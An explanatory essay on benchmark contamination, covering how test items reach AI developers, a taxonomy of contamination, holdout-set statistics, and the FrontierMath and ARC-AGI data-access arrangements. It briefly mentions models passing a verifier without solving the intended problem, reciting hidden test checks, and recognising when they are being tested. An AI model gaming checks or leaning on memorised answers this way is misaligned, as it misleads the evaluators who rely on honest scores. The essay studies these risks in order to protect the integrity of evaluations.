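# Sharing evaluation data with AI developers: the risks of disclosure and the case for third-party evaluators

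## What a developer can learn from someone else's test

Companies that train large language models report their progress mainly through tests, and governments, customers and journalists use the same tests to compare the models. Such a test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the replies. University groups, non-profit institutes and government bodies produce many of the best-known benchmarks. *Evaluation data* consists of a test's questions or tasks (each called an *item*), the answers, the scoring rules and the recorded results from earlier runs. The *developer*, the company that trains the model under test, often has access to some of this data. It may have paid for the test, the questions may pass through its servers, or the test's makers may share them in the hope of improving the model.

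Seeing the test material can raise a model's score without improving the ability the test measures. This is generally called *contamination*, which means that information about the test's answers reaches the model by a route other than the ability being tested. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, expect contamination even when developers behave honestly.

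### What each part of a test gives away

A developer can learn a lot from the questions alone. They show the topics, format and difficulty, and the developer can pay experts to write the answers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) warns of this risk with public leaderboards that keep only the answers secret, where a developer might label the questions itself without knowing that they belong to a benchmark. The questions may be useful for training even without correct answers. Researchers who test a chat model send each question with instructions for the task, and *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which further training on text with such instructions improved a model that never saw the right answers. If the developer also has the answers, it has complete training examples.

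Scoring code matters most where a model does a job instead of answering a question. In Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line, small programs hidden from the model check the finished work. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and does not specify how high or low each voice may go, although the checks enforce limits. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four vocal ranges when asked to list its instructions. A model might guess these ranges because they appear in textbooks, but guessing is a harder way to explain the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor. Given the same request, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so in 6. During ordinary work on the tasks, the counts were 9 and 1 out of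 63. An automatic judge made these counts from one attempt per task, and they do not show how the rules got into the model.

Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did in a run, contain the questions and usually the model's mistakes. Developers have a legitimate reason to want them, because they show which weaknesses to work on, but they also reveal what the test contains. Scores reveal the least, though scores for each item reveal more than a total, and a developer that can submit repeatedly can work out answers from totals.

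### How the material reaches the developer

The simplest way for a developer to get a test is for its makers to send the files. A developer can also get access by funding or owning the test. A company that commissions a test can write access into the contract, as OpenAI did with the mathematics test FrontierMath.

The least visible way for test questions to reach a developer's training data is through its own servers. Most of the strongest commercial models run only on machines that the developer controls or rents, so anyone who tests one with a secret question has to send the question to those machines. The developer may then store the question and train a later model on it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, list this as one of the ways test data ends up in training, along with the scraping of public tests and the use of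 public source material. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a question is no longer unknown once anyone has used it to test a closed model. They add that the company often won't know that a given query belongs to a test, which makes it harder to misuse the questions deliberately but also harder to filter them out of the next round of training data.

Evaluators can respond by withholding some items, or only their answers, from the developer as a *holdout set*. They can then compare scores on these items with scores on the shared ones. This gives only partial protection when the model is closed, because the evaluator can keep the answers private but the first run sends the questions to the developer's server.

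### What the developer can do with it

The crudest way to use someone else's test is to train on its items, and this can leave traces. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four public base models (models with little or no training after the first, largest stage) by letting each one keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given one problem from the coding test HumanEval, solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, each with its reference solution and one with a misspelling from the original ("examble"). Over many runs, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA, answers included. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0%. These results show how completely a model can absorb a test, though they don't show whether this was intentional. Nobody had to disclose anything for it to happen, because both tests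 have been public for years.

A developer can also train on test items that have been reworded, translated or given different numbers. Filters that look for matching strings of words miss these variants. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model of 13 billion parameters reached the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, after training on reworded test items.

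A developer that knows what kind of problem a test contains can also buy thousands of similar problems without using any of the originals. Scores then rise on the test and on very similar tasks. MaxxBench gives some idea of the size of the effect. Its makers took 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the checks to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The effect can also occur without a purchase. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) worked with Olmo 3, a model whose training data is open, and found that modern training collections already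 contain material that amounts to extra samples from the major reasoning tests. Training on such material gave narrow gains.

In *validation use*, the developer doesn't train on the items but runs the test on several versions of a model, or on several training methods, and keeps whichever scores best. Part of the winner's lead comes from luck, and part from a fit to these particular items. According to Bean and colleagues, the same process happens across a whole field. As everyone works to improve on a popular benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive, and the benchmark becomes a less reliable measure, as an overused validation set does.

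Finally, a developer that learns its results before anyone else can choose which to publish, and so affect how the public sees the model without changing the model itself.

A promise "not to train on the test" covers few of these uses. It plainly forbids training on the items, but whether it forbids training on a paraphrase depends on how one reads "the test". A developer could keep the promise and still buy similar data, use the items for validation or hold back a bad result, all of which are ordinary commercial behaviour. An evaluator who wants more protection has to name each prohibited use in the agreement, and most of these uses leave nothing in the training data for an auditor to find.

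### A worked example

Suppose a model can honestly solve 30% of the items in a test. A fifth of the items reached its training data, and it solves those 95% of the time. Write *a* for true ability, *f* for the share of items the model has seen and *m* for its success on them. The score is then

*s* = *f* · *m* + (1 − *f*) · *a* = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43.

The published figure is 43%, and readers can't tell from it whether the model could solve 43% of the items without having seen them. The inflation is *f*(*m* − *a*), here 13 points. A model with a true ability of 80% would gain only 3 points from the same leak, so leaks of equal size help weak models most and can put a weak model above a better one that never saw the test. In practice, *m* varies too. Angulo and colleagues cite a controlled study of machine translation in which contamination inflated an 8-billion-parameter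 model's scores about two and a half times as much as a 1-billion-parameter model's.

A holdout set would expose the leak in principle, because the model would score about 30% on it, but the leak is harder to detect with a small holdout set. With 50 held-out items and 300 shared ones, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 13 points falls just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. The comparison also detects only gains specific to the shared items. If the developer bought thousands of similar problems, the model would do better on the holdout set too, and the gap would close.

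Another remedy, if someone can identify the leaked items, is to recompute the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every leaked item wrong and keeps the total number of items the same. Across 20 benchmarks, this lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses 1.5 points.

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
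|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The new figure is a penalty, though, and it underestimates the model's ability. In the example above it would be 24%, below the true 30%, because the model could have solved some of the leaked items without the leak. Leaving the leaked items out of the total gives 24 correct out of 80, or 30%.

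The difference is large in the real data. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, marking leaked items wrong cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. But four-fifths of the items leaked, so the highest possible score was about 20%, and the model solved about 86% of the items it did not recite. Either it can do school arithmetic, or it had seen those items too and did not recite them. The leak is well established, but the recomputed score does not show which explanation is right, so the leak's effect on the ranking is much less certain.

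### Five types of contamination

The taxonomy that Angulo and colleagues published in August 2026 is useful mainly because it shows how little contamination can be prevented by keeping a test private. They sort contamination by the remedy that fails against it. They separate information that arrives during the test run from information that arrives during training, then divide the second group by what the information is about: the item, the source behind the item, the event that settled the answer, or the general kind of item. This gives five types.

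| Type | What the information concerns | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, word for word or reworded | Keeping the test private; removing its items from training data |
| Derivative | The document from which the authors wrote the item | Control over sources; items that need several sources together |
| Temporal | The event that later settled the answer | Items on matters still open when the model's training data ends |
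| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Altered or freshly generated items, with the change in score reported |
| Acquired | An answer the model finds during the run | Isolation of the run and review of its transcripts |

The running example is a private test in clinical genomics. Its makers never publish it, so its items cannot enter training data as long as the file stays isolated. This prevents direct contamination, but four other types remain possible. Derivative contamination can occur because the makers wrote the items from case reports published on the web, and a model that has read those reports can recall the link between a patient's symptoms and a gene without reasoning about the evidence. Temporal contamination occurs when an item asks the model to predict which gene will turn out to cause a disease, but the discovery came before the end of the training data, so the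 model need only remember it. Distributional contamination can affect even a new item, which may follow a template the model has seen thousands of times. One sign of this is that models which do well on fresh word problems often fail when somebody changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Lastly, acquired contamination can occur when a model with access to files or the web finds answers while it takes the test, so the makers cannot rule it out in advance for every later run.

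The scheme fits some of a developer's possible uses of a test better than others. Training on paraphrases counts as direct because keeping the test private would have prevented it. Training on purchased data of the same kind counts as distributional. Validation use has no row of its own, although choosing between model versions by their test scores carries a little information about the answers into the final model. Selective publication and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) fall outside the scheme because neither transfers answers to the model.

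Angulo and colleagues then checked how much published documents disclose about the five types. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme read 41 documents: twelve system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), twenty benchmark papers and nine third-party reports. They judged the first capability score in each document, so that the result would reflect usual practice rather than the best-documented case. After exclusions, 38 documents remained. Two of these (5%) fully reported a control against direct contamination, and about a fifth mentioned the subject at all. Three fully reported a control for the temporal type, three for the distributional type and none for the derivative type. Of the 21 documents where the question of answers acquired during a run applied, one fully reported a control. No document covered all five types, and none of the twelve system cards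 mentioned direct contamination in connection with the score under review.

These rates should be treated with some caution, partly because the two coders agreed poorly. They scored between 0.00 and 0.35, depending on the question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Much of that is an artefact of nearly every entry being "absent". Measured against a threshold set in advance that allows for this, their agreement passed on direct contamination but not on acquired contamination. The rule about the first score is also strict for system cards, which cover dozens of tests in limited space and may discuss contamination elsewhere.

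Zhang and colleagues used a more lenient standard. They checked whether developers of 30 leading models had either released their training data or published how much of a public test the data contained and how they measured it. Nine had, as of September 2024. By both this count and the stricter one, a typical score comes with no information about whether the model was trained on the test. Neither count covers the use of tests for validation.

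### The early advice, and what has changed

Researchers began to worry about the server route in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made closed models the main objects of study. Jacovi and colleagues proposed that if a developer could have trained on some test data, researchers should presume that it did. On that view, a single query containing test items spoils them for every later model from that company and its affiliates. They advised researchers to refuse to test closed models until the companies offered a way to exclude the data from training, and to use only cheap, single-use items on them in the meantime. They assumed that developers are sincere and want clean tests, and left to others the case of a developer determined to raise its score. That assumption is reasonable for accidental training on test data, but less so for validation use, which a sincere developer may regard as ordinary engineering.

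Many researchers exposed test data to OpenAI by entering it on ChatGPT's website. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers from ChatGPT's first year, 212 of which had run real evaluations. They counted only data entered through the website, because OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on that data but not on data sent through the API, the interface for programs. Ninety of the 212 papers (42%) had used the website, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. More than half of the datasets were exposed almost in full. Some had never been published, so OpenAI may have been the only party with a copy besides the researchers who made them.

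The count measures how much data was exposed to OpenAI and is not evidence that OpenAI trained on any of it. The total is also rough, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the whole dataset was exposed when a paper did not mention taking a sample, and because the count leaves out unpublished experiments.

The early critics soon got part of what they asked for. OpenAI excluded API data from training by default from 1 March 2023, and in the papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed, use of the chat website fell quickly after that month. These changes address careless leaks, but a rule about training does not settle how long the company stores the questions, which staff may read them, or whether it uses them to choose between models.

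The models have changed more than the terms have. In 2023 the evidence of contamination was mostly indirect, such as a model finishing a test question after seeing half of it or doing worse on newer problems. By late 2026 some models write out whole test sets unprompted, and many now work with tools, which makes the acquired route possible. Developers have also begun to give up on public tests. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) withdrew support for a set of software repair tasks that OpenAI had published in August 2024 and that the industry had come to use. It cited leakage into training data and faulty checks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

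### Why outsiders share tests anyway

The faulty checks point to one legitimate reason for sharing a test, since its errors remain if nobody else can read it. Hard tests contain mistakes, and the people who run the strongest models on them and study each failure are often best placed to find those mistakes. SWE-bench Verified began as an attempt to remove impossible tasks from an older benchmark, and OpenAI still found bad tasks in it eighteen months later.

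Disclosure also has scientific value, because if only one organisation holds the items, everyone else has to trust that they are sound and that the marking is fair. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to private test sets, and suggest that a trustworthy third party should hold a copy. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who use a test, because the host must run every evaluation itself or maintain a system that does. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five datasets with hidden answers and an official leaderboard. On average, the makers of 4.2 models per dataset cited the data but never submitted to the leaderboard, and reported results on the open development items instead.

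Some tests are meant to get flaws fixed. An evaluator who finds that a model will help with a biological weapon wants the developer to know exactly which requests got through. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing by the American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI, led to concrete improvements in its systems, including work on safeguards against biological misuse. This is the developer's own account, but the case for detailed reports is strong, because a vague report protects the test and leaves the flaw in place. Once the developer has seen the test items, however, they can no longer show whether it fixed the general weakness or only the reported cases, so the evaluator needs new items to check.

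The cost of new items may be the most common reason. Experts have to write problems that are still hard for the best models, and other experts have to check them. The companies whose models will be tested on these problems are among the few buyers that can afford them.

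## FrontierMath: a test commissioned and owned by OpenAI

FrontierMath is an unusually well-documented case of a developer paying for a test that the public then used to judge its models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced the set of several hundred hard mathematics problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can grade a model's answer. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in any model's training data, and much of the test's reputation rested on this. The paper that introduced FrontierMath did not name OpenAI as the company that had paid for it.

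### How the arrangement became public

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. Epoch updated its paper the same day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a footnote in the new version thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

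In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had been in the dark about the connection. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use them in training. Later that month, Epoch set out the terms in more detail. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, they were as follows:

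- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them.
- OpenAI has the statements and the solutions, except that for a holdout set of 50 problems it receives only the statements.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI permits it in writing.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

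These terms do not include the promise about training. Besiroglu described that promise as verbal, which drew immediate criticism, and several people urged Epoch to get it in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and companies can train on data without noticing. A written promise would at least have increased OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken it.

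### What Epoch told people, and when

Epoch's account changed on two points within about a week. In his apology, Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to the data. In the later clarification, Epoch AI wrote that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if the contract only prohibited naming OpenAI, and Besiroglu had mentioned that Epoch told some mathematicians about funding from an unnamed AI company. But under the clarification, Epoch bears more of the responsibility, because many contributors did not know an AI company was sponsoring the work even though Epoch was free to tell them.

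Besiroglu's reply also described the holdout set as already existing and unseen by OpenAI. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. He believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch then said in its clarification that it was "finalizing" the set and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements. So there was no finished holdout set when OpenAI announced its 25% score, and the one Epoch later finished was only partly hidden from OpenAI.

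The mathematicians had reason to expect more secrecy than this. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep the problems out of emails and online editors. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the complaint on LessWrong. Some contributors worried about the dangers of advanced AI and had seen the test as a way to warn the public of progress. They might have refused to write problems that could help an AI company improve its models. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a non-profit than from a company. But at least one contributor had guessed early on that there was an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. This mathematician drafted a resignation email but never sent it, and later thought staying had been right.

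OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about o3's training when the article came out on 21 January. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, told Meyer's colleague that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly, or used it to generate more training data. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 (o3's predecessor) or o3 "at all".

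This denial is broader than the promise not to train, because it also rules out using the problems for validation. It is fairly plausible, since the mathematicians seem to have started writing the problems around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them before it announced o3 in December. However, the statement covers only two models, and OpenAI has had the problems throughout the development of every later model.

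### Exclusive access as an advantage

Because OpenAI has the problems, it can use them for validation while a model is still in development. Rivals usually get a score when Epoch tests a model around its release, too late to help them build it. Hard problems with reliable answers are scarce, so feedback from them during development becomes more useful as older tests become too easy.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that no other company could get the same advantage, because Epoch could test rivals' models on the problems but could not show the problems to those companies. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who sees the exam early and gets help with the answers. He also thought the holdout set was an illusion, because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could hire others to do the same or pay the original authors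 for their solutions.

Romer is right that withholding the answers does not stop a determined buyer. But his scenario requires OpenAI to plan a deception and to trust the mathematicians it hires to keep quiet about it. The more ordinary dangers are that a file of solutions ends up in a training set by mistake, or that a team under pressure uses it. Withholding the solutions gives some protection against both.

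It is also unclear how much the exclusive access helped OpenAI. OpenAI could have commissioned similar problems privately and used them in the same way, in which case FrontierMath only saved it some time and gave it the chance to practise on the public benchmark itself. OpenAI did not gain a lasting lead. By June 2026, Anthropic, which had no such access, had the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5. Still, OpenAI's models might have scored lower without the access.

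### Two scores for o3

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did publish a test of o3 on 18 April 2025 (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s o3*), but it tested the version OpenAI had released to the public. That version scored about 10%, far below the 25% announced in December. To some readers, this looked like proof that the earlier figure was false.

The gap has several other possible explanations. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's result. Epoch AI's description of its testing methods, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, suggests three more reasons. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may also have allowed the model more computation per problem. Finally, OpenAI used an earlier set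 of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different test and had tried o3 before its release, found that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested (quoted in *Nobody’s perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks*). In Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI explains that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

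Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because the difference is about four standard errors. The change of problems probably doesn't explain all of it either. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every other problem would still score about 16%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the computation or the scaffold. These can change a score considerably. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 20% when it had eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could use a programming tool.

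The lower score is also mild evidence against the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI trained on the solutions. A model that has memorised an answer needs little computation to repeat it, so such training should have raised Epoch's result too, yet the model scored 10% on a set whose solutions OpenAI mostly had. The score is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI used the problems for validation, because that would not cause the model to memorise answers.

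### What 50 problems can detect

A small holdout set can miss even a sizeable leak, as in the earlier worked example. For FrontierMath, suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving any given problem, whether or not OpenAI has the solution. Epoch compares its score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the other 250. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

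√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A model that scored 25% on the held-out problems would have to score about 38% on the others.

By the formula from the previous section, a model that solves 95% of the problems it has memorised and 25% of the rest would reach this 13-point threshold only if it had memorised nearly a fifth of the shared problems, or about 47 of the 250. Epoch would have only about an even chance of detecting a leak of that size, since luck pushes the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. For a four-in-five chance of detection, the true gap would have to be about 19 points.

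Adding more shared problems would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. Even with an unlimited number of shared problems, the threshold would still be 12 points. Splitting the 300 problems evenly would lower it to about 10 points. To detect a gap of 5 points, Epoch would need nearly 600 problems in each group, for a total about four times what it commissioned.

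The calculation also assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. If the held-out problems are easier, a leak of the shared ones can go unnoticed because it may only raise the score on them to match the held-out score.

### The published comparisons

Epoch now publishes the access terms with some of its results. The test has four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and the fourth as research-level mathematics. OpenAI also paid for the fourth tier, which Epoch added later.

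Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports exactly how many problems and solutions OpenAI had from the version then in use, excluding the few problems Epoch had published as samples. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problem statements and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the statements and solutions of the other 20. Withholding the statements partly answers Romer's objection, since OpenAI cannot hire mathematicians to solve problems it has never received.

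Epoch AI has compared the two groups for several OpenAI models. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Part of the test | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result gave "no evidence of over-fitting" and that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, where five of the eight problems it solved over two runs were among the 20 withheld.

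These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's models had memorised much of Tier 4, but they don't rule out a smaller leak. The models did so much better on the withheld problems that those problems are probably easier. If the two groups were equally hard, the probability of a result as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would be about 3%, according to an exact test. A leak could therefore have raised the score on the harder shared problems and still left it below the score on the withheld ones. Other companies' models can be used to check this, because their developers never had the solutions. If Anthropic's and Google's models show the same gap, the difference in difficulty explains it. If OpenAI's models show a smaller gap than theirs, a leak becomes more likely.

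On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, scores were 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. With 53 withheld and 237 shared solutions, and scores near 50%, a gap needs to be about 15 points to be statistically significant, so this one could easily be chance. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about 5 points in favour of the withheld group to 25 points in favour of the shared one, which is compatible with either no leak or a serious one.

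Even the statements of the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems have passed through OpenAI's servers, because Epoch entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website to run GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch kept the solutions to itself. It took more care with DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through an independent hosting company for data security. It could do this because DeepSeek lets other companies run its model.

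### The errors found in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the share of problems with errors rose to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the revised test of 12 June 2026. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It removed 5 more from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, which left 338 of the original 350.

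The errors had mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed similar. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that draws partly on a secondary leaderboard, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the revision and 72.5% after it. The corrections alone can barely explain this rise. A model that had solved 17 of the 48 problems, kept credit for all 17 and then solved all 12 corrected ones would reach 29 of 41, or 71%. Some of the increase probably comes from differences between the runs.

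The errors also change how some older findings look. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. It estimated that the same models would stay below 70% however often they tried. Only about 58% of the problems were free of the errors that Epoch later found, so this apparent limit on the models' abilities was probably due in part to flaws in the test. The closeness of the 57% and 58% figures may be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem.

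There is a good case that secrecy delayed the discovery of the faults. Few people could read the problems, and Epoch could not share most of them without OpenAI's written permission. A rival whose model failed a problem could not see that the official answer was wrong. Digital Applied reports that early reviews found faults in about 1 problem in 20, far fewer than the later audit found.

Other evidence suggests that openness would have helped less than one might expect. One of the ten problems from Tiers 1–3 that Epoch had made public, in a sample dated February 2025, contained a mistake that Epoch corrected only in January 2026, although several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as worded. Errors also went uncorrected even though OpenAI had most of the private problems and their solutions. Mistakes remain in public tests for years too, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.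 Problems at this level take experts hours to check, and the large audit came once AI could do much of the checking. Secrecy probably delayed some corrections, but the difficulty of the mathematics seems to have mattered more. A small group of outside reviewers with access to the solutions and the right to report errors might have found many of the errors without publishing the test.

Errors in a secret test's answer key can reveal copying. A model that has learned the official solutions will tend to repeat their mistakes, whereas a model that works out the problem will give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Even a few repeated mistakes would be strong evidence of a leak, and this check does not need a large holdout set. The rise in scores after the correction fits models solving the problems better than it fits copying, at least where Epoch changed the answer but not the question.

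### Where the scores stand

The corrected test soon became too easy for the best models. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 for that model, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, which compares that older model with the current records, lists a best score of 100%.

A perfect score makes the dispute about leaks less important for Tier 4, because a model that solves every private problem has also solved those whose solutions Epoch withheld. But Tier 4 can then no longer distinguish between the best models, and the holdout set can no longer reveal a leak in them. A model that can solve every problem scores the same on those with shared solutions and those with withheld solutions, whether or not it has seen the answers.

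### Different terms for the open problems

For its next test, Epoch chose problems that nobody had solved. FrontierMath: Open Problems began with a pilot of 14 questions from research mathematics, supported by a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Epoch can make the questions public because there are no solutions to leak. It keeps private the verifiers, which are programs that check whether a proposed solution works. One problem, for example, asks for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Nobody knows how to find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. Once someone solves a problem, Epoch retires it, since later models could look up the answer.

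A verifier is still valuable to a developer because it can check thousands of attempts without a mathematician, both to test a model and to improve it. A model could also find a gap in the verifier and produce something that passes without solving the intended problem. Epoch expects some such cases and plans to report them and repair the verifiers.

Later in 2026, Epoch also introduced a benchmark that doesn't need private verifiers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Models must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Lean is free software, so any developer can check a proof without asking Epoch.

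Epoch sells access to the verifiers for Open Problems. Its announcement of the pilot, *FrontierMath*, commits Epoch to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". The fees help pay the mathematicians, whose work is the main cost. A buyer must tell Epoch and the problem's author whenever a verifier accepts a solution, and shares the right to publish it with them. A company therefore cannot keep its successes secret, but it does not have to report how often it failed.

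According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this test, and any party can buy access to the verifiers. As of July 2026, only OpenAI had bought it. OpenAI again had access that its rivals lacked, but this time they could buy it too.

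## ARC-AGI: protecting questions that must be sent to the developer

OpenAI had the FrontierMath problems because it had paid for them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, also takes money from AI companies but doesn't give them the questions in return. When ARC Prize announced donations from five AI developers, it said the money would help build a new version of the test and would not influence scores. Developers receive many of the questions anyway, because the foundation can only test a commercial model by sending questions to the company's servers. The foundation relies on the company's promise not to keep them, and in June 2026 Anthropic stopped making that promise by default for its strongest models.

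### The puzzles and the three sets

An ARC-AGI task is a small visual puzzle. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching output. For example, if every pair shows some outlined shapes and then the same shapes filled in, the right answer is the new grid with its shapes filled in. A language model receives each grid as rows of digits, with a different digit for each of the ten colours. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and the test taker gets two attempts per answer (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019.

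Each task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should not help with new ones. The rules need only ideas that young children have, such as objects and simple counting. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, each task was solved by at least two members of the public.

The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. It has to work out both the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

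The foundation divides each version into three sets and publishes the first. It never publishes the second, the *semi-private set*, but sends it to developers' servers whenever it tests a commercial model. It never sends the third set to those servers.

| Set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who receives the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks | 25 games | Anyone |
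| Semi-private | 120 tasks | 55 games | Developers whose models the foundation tests |
| Fully private | 120 tasks | 55 games | A few trusted parties who run the competition |

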